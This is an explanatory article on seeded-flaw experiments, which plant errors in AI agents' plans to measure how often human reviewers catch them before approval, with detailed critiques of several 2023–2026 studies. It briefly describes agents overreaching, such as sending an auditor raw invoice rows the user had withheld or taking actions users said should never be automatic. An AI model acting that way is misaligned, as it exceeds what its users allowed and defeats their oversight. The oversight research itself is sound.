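# Experiments that plant errors in AI agents' plans to see whether users catch them

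## What is a seeded-flaw experiment, and how is catching an error measured?

A seeded-flaw experiment tests how well people catch errors. Experimenters put a known error into some material, give it to reviewers, and count how many find it. Software engineers have tested code review this way for decades. Researchers now use the method to test users of AI agents, which often show a plan and wait for permission before carrying it out. Developers intend that pause as a safeguard, but it offers no protection if users approve bad plans as readily as good ones.

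### Agents, plans and approval

An AI agent is a system that perceives an environment and takes actions in it on its own. This definition follows *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, by Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, which gives examples such as agents that schedule meetings, book flights, order food or buy groceries. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) distinguishes agents, which carry out many steps without a person directing each one, from chatbots, which return a single output for each query.

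An AI agent can do damage when it acts. Bansal and colleagues mention, for example, that an agent could spend money in ways the user never intended or overwrite the family photos. Many products therefore have the agent write a plan, a list of the steps it proposes to take, and show it to the user before acting. The user's approval gives the agent permission to go ahead.

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, shows how this worked in late 2026. In its plan mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan. The software blocks edits until the user approves, except in terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions altogether. The user then has three main choices:

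- approve the plan and let the agent continue in "auto mode", where a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place;
- approve the plan but review each edit individually;
- refuse, and tell the agent what to change.

The user can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. Someone who picks auto mode may well have no further say until the work is finished, so catching an error in time depends heavily on that brief reading of the plan. xAI's *Plan Mode* documentation page describes much the same arrangement, in which the agent drafts a plan for approval before it edits anything.

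Plans can be short. One of Anthropic's courses includes a sample plan for a self-service page that displays the status of claims. The plan lists the files that will change, three steps of work, one risk (a server that limits requests to 50 a second) and the tests that will show whether the page works. Plans for everyday errands look similar without the file names. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) was an experiment with an agent that handled tasks such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. Its plans were numbered steps with up to two levels of sub-steps.

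### One plan in four versions

Suppose a user writes, "Free up space on the shared drive. Move project folders that nobody has opened since 2023 to the archive, but leave the Harlow project where it is." Here is an invented plan for this request, with three ways to plant an error in it.

| Step | Clean plan | Wrong step | Missing step | Dropped constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List project folders that nobody has opened since 2023, except Harlow | List project folders created before 2023, except Harlow | List project folders that nobody has opened since 2023, except Harlow | List project folders that nobody has opened since 2023 |
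| 2 | Copy them to the archive | Copy them to the archive | Copy them to the archive | Copy them to the archive |
| 3 | Check that every copy is complete | Check that every copy is complete | Delete the originals | Check that every copy is complete |
| 4 | Delete the originals | Delete the originals | Send the user a list of what moved | Delete the originals |
| 5 | Send the user a list of what moved | Send the user a list of what moved | | Send the user a list of what moved |

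All four read sensibly. With the wrong step, a folder from 2022 that staff use every day disappears from the drive. With the missing step, the agent deletes the originals whether or not the copying worked. With the dropped constraint, the agent archives Harlow if nobody has opened it lately. A reviewer can discover this only by checking the request, because the plan is coherent without the constraint. A missing step and a dropped constraint are both omission flaws, which means the error is something left out of the plan.

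*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) uses six categories of planning error, including missed sub-tasks, violated constraints and steps in an impossible order. *APTBench* (2025) comes close to providing a procedure for turning correct plans into flawed ones: moving a step ahead of one it depends on, removing an essential step, or inserting a harmful one, then renumbering the steps so that no gap reveals the change. Both were built to test AI models, but experimenters could also show the flawed plans to people.

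### Running the experiment

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), a study of 214 people, comes closest so far to a seeded-flaw experiment on whole plans. Its main purpose was to compare several cognitive forcing functions, which are prompts that make users stop and think before they proceed. Its design also shows what any seeded-flaw experiment involves.

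The researchers chose five office writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a city council. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote a plan for each task, six steps long except in the short warm-up. For three of the tasks, the researchers told the model to include a particular kind of error: an incorrect step in one plan, a missing step in another, and irrelevant extra steps in the third. They inspected the results by hand and aimed for mistakes that an AI system could plausibly make by misreading the task, because an obvious one would test very little.

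Each flawed plan contained exactly one error. With two errors, a scorer could not be sure which one prompted an objection. The other two plans were clean, meaning they had no known flaw. Clean plans show how often participants object when nothing is wrong, and they keep participants from learning to expect an error in every plan.

All participants saw the same five plans. They rated how ready each AI response was for use and wrote feedback on it, and the researchers compared that feedback with the list of planted errors. Participants saw each plan together with a draft that followed from it and contained the same error, so a person who caught the flaw may have spotted it in the draft. The study therefore measures how people review a plan and finished work together.

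Writing the answer key takes judgment about what counts as an error. *StepBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models write procedures, accepts differences in wording, level of detail and order, as well as harmless additions, as long as the necessary actions remain. It fails a procedure only for contradictions, incoherence, missing essentials, or counterproductive or needlessly repeated steps. Some irrelevant extra steps would pass by that standard, but Ghosh and colleagues count irrelevant steps as errors, so a reviewer who accepts such a step could be scored as correct under the first standard and as having missed an error under the second.

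Instead of planting errors, researchers could collect flawed plans that a model produced by itself. These flaws are real, but the experimenter has much less control over them. *Plan-Then-Execute*, for example, used six tasks, three with correct plans and three with imperfect plans written by GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. The imperfect plans all happened to be for the tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier (two money transfers and a repair booking), and the correct plans were all for the less risky ones. If users trusted the imperfect plans less, the reason might be the flaws or the higher risk.

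Seeding can remove that doubt. The experimenter can show half of the participants the intact credit card plan and the other half the same plan with only one step altered. Ghosh and colleagues used a single version of each task and put each kind of error in a different task. They acknowledge that they therefore cannot tell which kind is hardest to detect.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, came closer to the ideal, though they tested written-out reasoning rather than plans. They compared six ways of presenting an AI model's reasoning, and natural errors are hard to hold constant across six formats. So they kept only problems that the model had solved correctly in all six (27 of 140 candidates), planted one error in each selected solution and verified it by hand. Where the material allowed, they rotated the errors among participants,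 so that a presentation that was flawed for one person was correct for another. Verification also makes scoring more reliable, because a plan with a natural flaw may well contain others that the experimenters overlooked, and a reviewer who objected to one of those would be right but marked wrong.

### Noticing, locating, rejecting and repairing

A reviewer who "catches" a flaw may have noticed that something is wrong, located the faulty step, rejected the plan, or repaired it. Studies often treat these as the same outcome, although one can happen without the others.

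People can often tell that something is wrong without being able to find the error. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 students to judge worked solutions to school mathematics problems and to name the faulty step in any they thought wrong. Students who read the solutions as plain text gave the right verdict 73.5% of the time but picked out the faulty step only 66.1% of the time, so some knew that a solution was wrong without knowing where. A user who knows only that an agent's plan is wrong may know enough to stop the agent, but not enough to tell it what to change.

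People can also notice a flaw and let it through. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve people use a web-browsing agent. One participant saw an error in the result and found it acceptable. Approval alone therefore does not prove that a reviewer missed the flaw.

This point matters most when the supposed flaw is overreach, an action that goes beyond what the user asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) first asked people which kinds of action an assistant should take automatically, take only after asking, or never take. One group then set standing rules and supervised a simulated day in which the software asked for their decision whenever their rules required it. People in this group were asked about 56 overreach actions of a kind they had earlier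 said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. They may have misread the request on the screen, or seeing a concrete case may have changed their minds; Yan cannot tell which. Yan designed the study to separate two standards that can conflict: whether the assigned task required an action, and whether the user wanted the assistant to take that kind of action automatically, only after asking, or never. For example, booking an airport ride that the user requested is part of the task, but the user may still want to be asked before the money is spent.

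The opposite mismatch occurs when a reviewer rejects a plan for a reason unrelated to the planted error. A reviewer might send back the archive plan because the list in step 5 seems unnecessary, without noticing that Harlow is about to move. If the experiment recorded only clicks on a "reject" button, this would count as a success. Written feedback guards against this mistake, which is a good reason to use the more laborious scoring that Ghosh and colleagues chose.

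Repair is the hardest step for the reviewer. Someone who senses that the archive plan deletes files too early still has to work out that a check belongs between copying and deleting, and then add it. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, some participants could add, delete, edit and split steps, and the researchers scored trust and repair separately. A user's trust counted as well calibrated if they trusted a plan of the highest quality or distrusted any other. The researchers graded the plan itself from 1 to 5 on how well it covered the requirements and the necessary details. A user who rightly distrusts a plan but fails to fix it can therefore score well on trust and badly on repair.

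### Catch rate, false alarms and d′

The catch rate is the share of flawed items that reviewers identify as flawed, and the flawed items they let pass are misses. A false alarm is an objection to an item with no flaw, and the false-alarm rate is the share of such items that reviewers object to. Ghosh and colleagues use "overreliance" for accepting a flawed response and "underreliance" for rejecting one with no flaw.

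A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate. In their study of approval screens, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) explain that a screen can reduce unsafe approvals simply by making people reject everything. They therefore gave every participant six unsafe proposals and six benign ones, and reported the approval rate for each kind.

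Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, does not solve the problem, because it depends on the mix of flawed and correct items. Zhou and colleagues showed each student nine wrong solutions and one correct one. A student who pressed "incorrect" ten times without reading would have scored 90%, while the highest average among their four groups was 85.6%. Nothing suggests that students did this, but a design with one correct item per person can hardly distinguish careful reading from general suspicion. A higher score for one display over another could reflect either.

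Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, offers a way to separate the two. It assumes that every item arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Flawed items arouse more on average, but the amounts vary and overlap, and the reviewer objects whenever suspicion passes a personal threshold. If both sets of amounts follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with the same spread, two numbers describe the reviewer:

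d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the reviewer cannot tell flawed items from clean ones. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. It is positive for people who are reluctant to object, negative for people who object readily, and zero for people who lean neither way.

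Take two imaginary groups of reviewers.

| | Catch rate | Misses | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 60% | 10% | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Group B | 70% | 30% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 |

For group A, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, a difference of 1.03. For group B, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.40) is −0.253, a difference of 0.78. Group B catches far more flaws because it objects more often, but it is worse at telling flawed plans from clean ones. If group A lowered its threshold for objecting enough to catch 70% of flaws, the same formula predicts false alarms on about 31% of clean plans, compared with group B's 40%.

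Group A is not necessarily the better safeguard. If a bad plan could wipe a company's files, a reviewer who stops 70% of bad plans may be worth having despite many needless objections. Measuring d′ and c helps show why a catch rate changed. A warning to "be careful" may only shift the threshold, c, while a display that makes flaws easier to see should raise d′. The catch rate alone cannot distinguish these effects. In daily work, the trade-off between catching flaws and raising needless objections also depends on how rare real flaws are.

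The measure requires enough clean plans per participant. A participant who sees only two can only have a false-alarm rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, and z is infinite at 0% and 100%. Experimenters therefore have to pool answers across people, adjust the extreme values or fit a statistical model to all the verdicts at once. Pooling hides differences between people, because a group average can combine some who approve everything with others who approve nothing.

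### What the reviewer is looking at

Experiments on the oversight of agents ask people to review four kinds of things: a whole plan, a single proposed action, a trace, or finished work. Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, lets users review all four. They can edit the plan before it runs, must approve irreversible actions, can follow a running record of what the agent does, and receive a final answer to check.

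A reviewer sees the whole plan before the agent acts and can change it with a few words. But the plan describes intentions in general terms, and the agent may depart from it, so correctly approving a plan with no errors doesn't guarantee that the steps that follow will be right. Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which experienced developers took the shortcut of treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

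A single action is more definite because it names a particular file or payment, but it lacks context. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is approved and the file name is harmless, but the file contains the raw invoice rows that the user wanted to keep back. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, a breach that a reviewer can see only by reading several steps together. A reviewer who approves the action after seeing only the last step has not been careless, so a low catch rate in such a case reflects what the screen shows more than how careful the reviewer is.

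A trace is the record of an agent's reasoning or actions, as opposed to the plan shown beforehand. It contains the context that a single action lacks, but is usually much longer. The mathematics solutions in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues and the reasoning formats that Lim and colleagues compared are both traces. Readers can check a line of arithmetic in these traces against the line above it, but they often have to check a plan against something outside it, such as the user's request or the state of the shared drive.

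A reviewer can compare finished work with what they wanted. But by then the agent has already sent the payment or moved the folder, so finding the error no longer prevents it.

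## How often do people notice an error planted in an AI's written plan?

In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, the 214 participants missed planted errors more often than they objected to plans that had none, which in signal detection theory means they had a high threshold for objecting. It is hard to tell exactly how many of the planted errors they caught, because Ghosh and colleagues chart the rates for each task and group but report only the order of the rates and the results of significance tests in the text.

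The researchers report as their main finding that a review prompt asking about the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance, meaning that fewer people accepted flawed work. The data support a narrower claim, that this question worked better than one other question. The evidence that it worked better than no question depends on a statistical analysis that the researchers seem to have coded backwards.

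### The five tasks and their flaws

All participants did the same five writing tasks in the same order.

| Task | Planted flaw | Source text | AI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Library notice (warm-up) | None | 22 words | 45 words |
| 2. Report on reviews of an app | Incorrect step: emphasise the positives | 971 words | 521 words |
| 3. Essay in favour of importing prescription drugs | None | 944 words | 651 words |
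| 4. Summary of city council minutes | Missing step: list the action items | 592 words | 510 words |
| 5. Summary of a news article | Two irrelevant steps | 465 words | 118 words |

In task 2, participants played a researcher who reports to an app's design team. In many of the app's reviews, users complained that notes failed to sync or reminders vanished. But step 5 of the plan was for the AI to emphasise what users liked, and the draft described a largely positive experience with minor friction. The plan was internally consistent, but anyone who had read a few dozen reviews had good reason to object.

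The council task was to send the mayor the key decisions, discussions and action items from a set of minutes. The plan had no step for action items and ended with a note of thanks instead. This flaw is debatable because the minutes, which concern closing an alley so that a local technology company can expand, contain no obvious follow-up tasks. A careful reviewer might have noticed the missing step and concluded that it wasn't needed.

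The news article reported that Anne Frank probably died at least a month earlier than historians had thought. Executives at the Anne Frank House wanted a short summary of the factual findings so they could update the museum. Two steps in the plan did not serve this purpose. One sorted the article into themes, and the other stressed Anne Frank's resilience and the symbolic importance of her diary.

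### How the researchers scored the answers

For each task, participants read the request and the source text, then pressed a button that revealed the plan, followed by the draft. They rated how ready the work was from 1 to 5. They then saw the review prompt, if their group had one, rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers asked them to write whatever would improve the plan or draft, or "No feedback", and offered a bonus for good answers. Even participants without a review prompt therefore had a stronger reason to look for problems than a user who only has to click "approve".

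The researchers checked the feedback against their list of planted errors. An answer scored 1 if it identified the planted error, or if it raised no false objection to work without one, and 0 otherwise. They called the average score accuracy. They also reported misses (on tasks 2, 4 and 5) and false alarms (on tasks 1 and 3) separately, as overreliance and underreliance.

This scoring relies on an incomplete list of errors. The plan may have contained only the planted error, but the draft for the council task contains others. It calls the vote unanimous and credits the motion to a particular councilmember, whereas the garbled minutes show only that the motion carried. A participant who objected only to the word "unanimously" would have been right but would have scored 0 for missing the planted error.

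The measure of false alarms is also weak, because it rests on only two clean tasks. One was a 45-word notice about library opening hours, a quiet-study wing and room booking, which gave people little to object to. Only the other task, the essay, is much use for estimating how often reviewers find fault with a substantial piece of clean work.

### The four review conditions

The researchers assigned people in rotation to one of four conditions:

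- **No prompt** (60 people). Participants clicked "Proceed" and went on to their final rating and feedback.
- **Assumptions** (45 people). Participants chose at least one step of the plan and said what the AI had taken for granted in proposing it. They could tick ready-made answers or write their own.
- **What-if** (50 people). Participants picked the most critical step and described what would happen if it failed or changed.
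- **Both** (59 people). Participants answered the assumptions question and then the what-if questions.

Rotation should produce groups of equal size, and the researchers attribute the differences to people who quit before the end. If so, about 15 more people quit the assumptions group than the group with no prompt. Impatient people are probably more likely to quit, so a group that has lost more of them may review more carefully whatever the prompt. The group with both prompts had the most work but was almost as large as the group with no prompt, so the extra effort can't fully explain the difference in dropouts. The four groups did not differ significantly in how much they used or trusted AI tools. The difference in their scores for enjoying difficult thinking was of borderline significance (p = 0.05).

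The prompts had no right answers, but the ready-made answers to the assumptions question hinted at some of the planted errors. GPT-4o wrote these answers for each step. For the last step of the council plan, one read "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness," which mentioned the action items the plan had left out. For the flawed step in the app report, one mentioned a balanced view of positives and negatives, which the step lacked. Participants chose which steps to examine, so not everyone saw these hints, but on average they opened questions for several steps per task.

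The what-if questions used the same template for every task and contained no such hints. The two groups that saw the assumptions question came first and second in accuracy. They may have reflected more deeply or read a clue. An experimenter could separate these explanations by asking about assumptions without offering ready-made answers.

### Which groups caught more

In the raw data, the assumptions group had the highest accuracy, the fewest misses and the fewest false alarms. The group with both prompts had the next highest accuracy, followed by the control group and the what-if group. If those differences were real, the assumptions group would have been better at telling flawed work from clean work, not just more or less willing to object.

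However, few of these differences were statistically significant. The assumptions group and the what-if group differed significantly in misses (p = 0.008 after correction for the number of comparisons) and accuracy (corrected p = 0.04). No other difference in misses, accuracy or false alarms was significant, including those between either group and the control.

The group sizes and reported test statistics imply that the miss rates of the assumptions and what-if groups differed by at most about 20 percentage points, and their accuracy by at most about 13.

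The difference between the two prompts could mean that the assumptions question helped or that the what-if question did harm. The what-if group had the most misses of the four groups, including the control group, which had no prompt. This may be because people who imagine a step failing take for granted that the step belongs in the plan, and the exercise doesn't help them notice a missing step. But the what-if group did not differ significantly from the control group, so this is only a guess.

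Even the significant result has a p-value that is probably too low. The reported statistics imply about 285 judgements, three from each of the 95 people in the two groups, so the test counts every judgement as if it came from a different person. Someone who skims one plan will probably skim the next, so these judgements carry less information than 285 from separate people would.

### A model that seems to run backwards

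Ghosh and colleagues knew about this problem and also fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for some people being more accurate than others across all their tasks. The model also adjusts for the task and for participants' thinking styles and experience with AI. Its outcome is overall accuracy on flawed and clean tasks combined, so it doesn't separately estimate how often people missed errors.

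Its results contradict the raw data. The odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group came out at 0.45 times the odds in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.75, p = 0.002). If that estimate is right, the prompt that the researchers recommend made people considerably less likely to give accurate feedback.

| Condition | Accuracy in the raw data | False alarms in the raw data | Accuracy according to the model | Accuracy if the model's coding is reversed |
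|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Highest | Fewest | 33% | 67% |
| Both | Second | Second fewest | 42% | 58% |
| No prompt | Third | Most | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | Lowest | Second most | 58% | 42% |

The model ranks the four groups in exactly the opposite order. Adjusting for differences between people can change a ranking, but an exact reversal would be a strange coincidence.

The task results give stronger evidence of a coding error. In the raw data, people were generally less accurate on the flawed tasks than on the clean ones, but in the model they were more accurate. Differences between participants cannot explain this reversal, because every participant did all five tasks.

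The appendix defines the outcome as 1 for a correct answer, but Ghosh and colleagues interpret the result there as showing that the assumptions prompt made people less likely to be wrong about whether an error was present. That interpretation makes sense only if 1 stood for a wrong answer. Most likely, the researchers or their software swapped the codes in the model, and the researchers then described parts of the output as if the original codes still applied.

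If so, the odds ratio should be inverted, and the assumptions group would have had about 2.2 times the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback (1 divided by 0.45). That would be the paper's best evidence that the prompt works better than no prompt. But the appendix is also inconsistent about this comparison. Its list of pairwise comparisons, adjusted for the number of comparisons, gives a p-value of 0.33 for the difference between the assumptions group and the control group. With four groups, an unadjusted p-value of 0.002 should rise to only about 0.01. The list also gives a smaller p-value (0.06) for the difference between the assumptions group and the group with both prompts, although that difference is half as large and the groups are similar in size. Some of the labels in the list are probably wrong as well.

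The percentages in the table are the model's predictions for a typical participant after adjustment. They combine catching errors with leaving clean work alone, so they shouldn't be read as catch rates, and the table doesn't show what share of people spotted the missing action items. The model's 25-point gap between the assumptions and what-if groups is about twice the largest gap that the raw data allow.

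In the experiment, people who answered the assumptions question gave more accurate feedback and missed fewer planted errors than people who answered the what-if question. They may also have been more accurate than people with no prompt, if the coding is reversed, as it appears to be. The experiment does not establish that they caught more planted errors than people with no prompt. Settling that would require checking the codes and reanalyzing the original data with misses as the outcome.

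In the survey by Ghosh and colleagues, the group with both prompts gave the highest ratings for helpfulness, and the ratings for the two single prompts did not differ significantly. These results do not support their statement that participants perceived the what-if question as the most helpful.

### Reading the plan or reading the draft

Each draft repeated the error in its plan, so a participant who wrote that the app report was too rosy could have noticed this in either the plan or the draft.

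The researchers also watched 12 other people do three of the tasks while thinking aloud. Four read the plan first and used it to orient themselves in the draft, five went to the draft first, and three used the plan mainly as a reference. If the online participants in the main experiment behaved similarly, many of them may have caught the error by starting from the draft rather than the plan.

An agent that asks for permission before acting shows the user only the plan, so the user can't catch an error by seeing its result in a draft. The user sees the step "emphasize commonly cited positives" but not the glowing report that results from it. Including a draft could raise catch rates by making the consequences of a bad step visible, or lower them by drawing the reader's attention away from a six-step plan to 500 words of fluent prose. Testing this would require showing the same flawed plan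 to some people with the draft and to others without it.

In the interviews, participants who had concentrated on the draft or skipped the plan said they had to look at individual steps to answer the prompts, and many then returned to the source text as well. One participant began the app report unsure how to check it. After the question about assumptions, this person went back to one of the steps and objected that the AI seemed to rely on information that the reviews did not contain. The question led this participant to read the plan closely and make a concrete criticism, but not to find the error that the researchers had planted.

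Six of the 12 participants liked the assumptions question best, four preferred the what-if question, and one preferred no prompt. Several found the what-if question more demanding. Participants did the same two tasks three times, once in each condition, so they already knew the material by the second round.

Accuracy differed significantly between every pair of tasks, but each kind of flaw appeared in only one task, so these differences are not a basis for ranking the flaws. The task order was also fixed, and participants had been working for most of an hour when they reached the irrelevant steps in task 5. By then they may have been tired or may have learned what to look for.

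### An easier check: block puzzles in 2023

Some plans are much easier to check. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave 48 people a puzzle and a plan written by GPT-4. The participants judged whether GPT-4's plan was correct and then submitted a plan of their own. Three accepted an incorrect plan, and two of them submitted it as their answer. The errors were GPT-4's own rather than planted.

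The miss rate was probably higher than 3 in 48, or 6%, because only people who saw a wrong plan could miss an error. Valmeekam and colleagues do not report how many people did, but GPT-4 solved 206 of the 600 puzzles in their collection, or 34%, when given one worked example. If the researchers drew the study's puzzles at random from that collection, about 32 of the 48 people saw a wrong plan. Three misses out of 32 would be a miss rate of about 9%, and so a catch rate of roughly 90%. Chance differences in which puzzles were drawn could move the miss rate a few points in either direction.

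An earlier, smaller round by Valmeekam and colleagues used plans from InstructGPT-3, an older model that solved under 7% of the puzzles. Four of 22 participants thought the suggested plan was correct, and two submitted it. Nearly all of those plans must have been wrong, so as many as one person in five may have missed the error. The groups were so small that chance could explain the difference between the two rounds.

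The puzzles come from Blocksworld, a standard test for planning software. Three to five coloured blocks stand on a table or on each other, and the player has to arrange them in a given way. The player can hold only one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it.

Suppose that a yellow block sits on an orange one, a red block sits on a blue one, and the goal is to get orange on top of red. Someone proposes this plan:

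1. Lift yellow off orange.
2. Pick up orange.
3. Stack orange on red.

The plan fails at step 2 because the player is still holding yellow. A reviewer can find this error by following the blocks one move at a time and checking each move against the rules, which takes no judgement or outside knowledge. The researchers recommended using pen and paper. The plan is correct if every move is legal and the last one produces the right arrangement.

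The app report offers no such procedure, and no rule forbids a step that emphasises positives. To see that the step is wrong, a reviewer has to read the complaints, think about what a design team needs, and decide that the emphasis would mislead the team. The definition of an error is different too. GPT-4's own plan for the puzzle above also moved the red block onto the table, which the goal did not require. The checking software accepted the plan because unnecessary moves are harmless as long as they are legal, whereas Ghosh and colleagues counted unnecessary steps as a flaw.

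Reviewers in the puzzle study had other advantages. They were warned that the AI could make mistakes and were asked directly whether its suggestion was correct. They stood to gain a dollar for a valid plan and lose 50 cents for an invalid one. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), 30 participants could also earn a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones.

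Above all, GPT-4 was wrong about two times in three. Valmeekam and colleagues do not report how many people rejected correct plans, so we can't tell how much of the 90% came from suspicion and how much from checking. Users also learn to be wary of a model that fails this often, as they would not with a more reliable one.

Catching the error did not guarantee a valid plan. Although the puzzle's rules fit on half a page, 15 of the 48 people who had GPT-4's help submitted an invalid plan, compared with 10 of the 49 who worked alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At most two of those 15 submitted GPT-4's wrong answer, and the rest made other mistakes.

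## When people can edit a flawed plan, do they repair it?

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, most people did not repair the flawed plan. Of 121 participants who could edit the agent's plans, only 14 got a correct result on the task whose plan most needed repair. Participants also spoiled roughly one in nine of the plans that were initially correct.

The flaws were GPT-3.5-turbo's own, in the plans for three of the six tasks that the researchers selected.

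### Six tasks and three flaws

The 248 participants, recruited online, each did all six tasks in random order. The researchers varied whether people could edit the plan and whether they could take part in its execution, which made four groups of 60 to 64 people. Those who could take part in the execution could approve, correct or replace each of the agent's actions. The others watched the agent run the plan on its own.

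The agent worked in a simulation and turned each main step of the plan into exactly one action, such as a currency purchase, taking the details from the sub-steps. A tutorial explained this unusual rule to participants. Two of the three flaws follow from the rule.

- **Currency exchange.** The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and also to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan put both transactions under one main step, so the agent made the purchase and skipped the sale. The repair was to split the step in two.
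- **Credit card.** The user gave the last five digits of a card and asked the agent to check the debt, pay 12,000 dollars towards it and look up the coming bills. The plan had no step for finding the full card number. The repair was to add one.
- **Television repair.** The user wanted a repair visit at 6 p.m. the next day and the reservation number. The plan ended with a step for notifying the user, but the agent had no action for that. In the researchers' sample run, it submitted the repair request a second time instead. The repair was to delete the step.

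The correct plans were for setting alarms, booking a return flight between London and Amsterdam, and arranging a week in Japan.

Participants who could edit had tools for adding, deleting, rewriting and splitting steps, a button that showed the actions available to the agent, and another that reopened the editing instructions. The researchers paid a five-pence bonus for every top-rated plan and every correct result.

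They rated each edited plan on this scale:

1. The plan does not cover the user's requirements.
2. It covers them but breaks the format, for example by putting two actions in one main step.
3. It covers them, but at least one step leads to the wrong kind of action.
4. It covers them, but some details are missing or wrong.
5. It covers all the requirements and gives all the necessary details.

The currency plan started at 2, the credit card and television plans at 3, and the others at 5.

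### Trust hardly depended on the plan

At the planning stage, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Their answer counted as calibrated if they trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted any other plan. Among the 127 people who could not edit the plans, between 3% and 21% distrusted each imperfect plan, depending on the task and group, while 81% to 97% trusted each correct one.

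Converting the percentages into counts shows that these people distrusted imperfect plans 48 times out of 381 and correct plans also 48 times out of 381. If distrust counts as an objection, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate were both 13%, and d′ was zero. Approving nearly everything could therefore explain why they seemed to judge the correct plans well and the imperfect ones badly.

The researchers report a strong correlation (0.72) between a plan's quality and calibrated trust, and conclude that people calibrate their trust better when the plan is good. But trusting every plan would produce the same pattern, because that trust would be right for the good plans and wrong for all the others. Trust itself barely correlated with plan quality (0.06), and correlated more strongly with perceived risk (−0.29).

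The researchers asked people about the outcome but scored their answers by the quality of the plan, which often did not match the outcome. This table covers the 63 people who could neither edit the plan nor intervene in its execution.

| Task | Plan rating | Trusted the plan | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
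| Alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Anyone who trusted the credit card plan counted as poorly calibrated, but trusting it was reasonable because it usually worked. In each of the four groups, the agent completed the task correctly in 66% to 78% of cases. The researchers say in their appendix that the agent cannot do the task properly without the full card number, and they do not explain the discrepancy.

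The opposite happened with the trip to Japan, where the plan was correct but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. People who doubted the outcome were usually right, but the researchers scored them as wrong.

So the 3% to 21% range understates how sensible people's answers were on the credit card task. But people may still have been unable to tell good plans from bad. Their trust stayed between 79% and 94%, while success ranged from 0% to 98%.

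### What editing did to the plans

In the next table, the first figure in each pair is for people who left execution to the agent, and the second is for people who could intervene in it.

| Task | Original rating | Mean rating after editing | Correct results without editing | Correct results with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3 / 2.4 | 0% / 0% | 10% / 13% |
| Credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 / 2.9 | 78% / 72% | 66% / 75% |
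| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 / 2.9 | 44% / 42% | 36% / 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 / 4.8 | 95% / 89% | 75% / 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 98% / 91% | 92% / 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 / 4.6 | 6% / 23% | 3% / 22% |

The currency plan was the only one that editing improved on average. The 10% and 13% together amount to 14 of the 121 people. The mean ratings are consistent with those 14 raising the plan from 2 to 5 and everyone else leaving it at 2, though other combinations are possible.

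Of the 121 people, 104 edited at least one plan, so the plans did not go unrepaired for lack of editing. Together, people split steps 126 times, slightly more than the 121 splits needed to repair everyone's currency plan. They deleted steps 394 times, more than three times as often as the television plan required, yet the average rating of that plan fell. Many of these edits must have been in the wrong place or left the repair unfinished.

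People who missed the flaw in the currency plan could not correct for it later. None of the 64 people who could intervene during execution but not edit the plan completed both transactions. They could change an action the agent proposed, but could not add one the plan had left out.

Meanwhile, the ratings of each of the three correct plans fell by a statistically significant amount. The researchers do not report how many plans people spoiled, but their other figures allow an estimate. The 248 participants received three correct plans each, or 744 in total, but only 717 plans had the top rating after editing, so participants spoiled at least 27. They spoiled more if the 717 include repaired plans. If all 14 people who succeeded at the currency task had top-rated plans, participants spoiled 41 of the 363 correct plans they could edit, or 11%.

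Even this figure may be too low, because the researchers excluded as outliers four people who each produced more than three low-quality plans. All four must have been able to edit their plans, since only one of the original plans was rated that low.

Damage to a plan did not always affect the result. Editing significantly reduced correct results only for the alarm task. Some flight plans were also rated lower after editing, but about nine in ten still worked. The alarm plan's average rating was 4.3 in one editing group and 4.8 in the other, although both groups had the same editing tools. Some of that gap may be chance.

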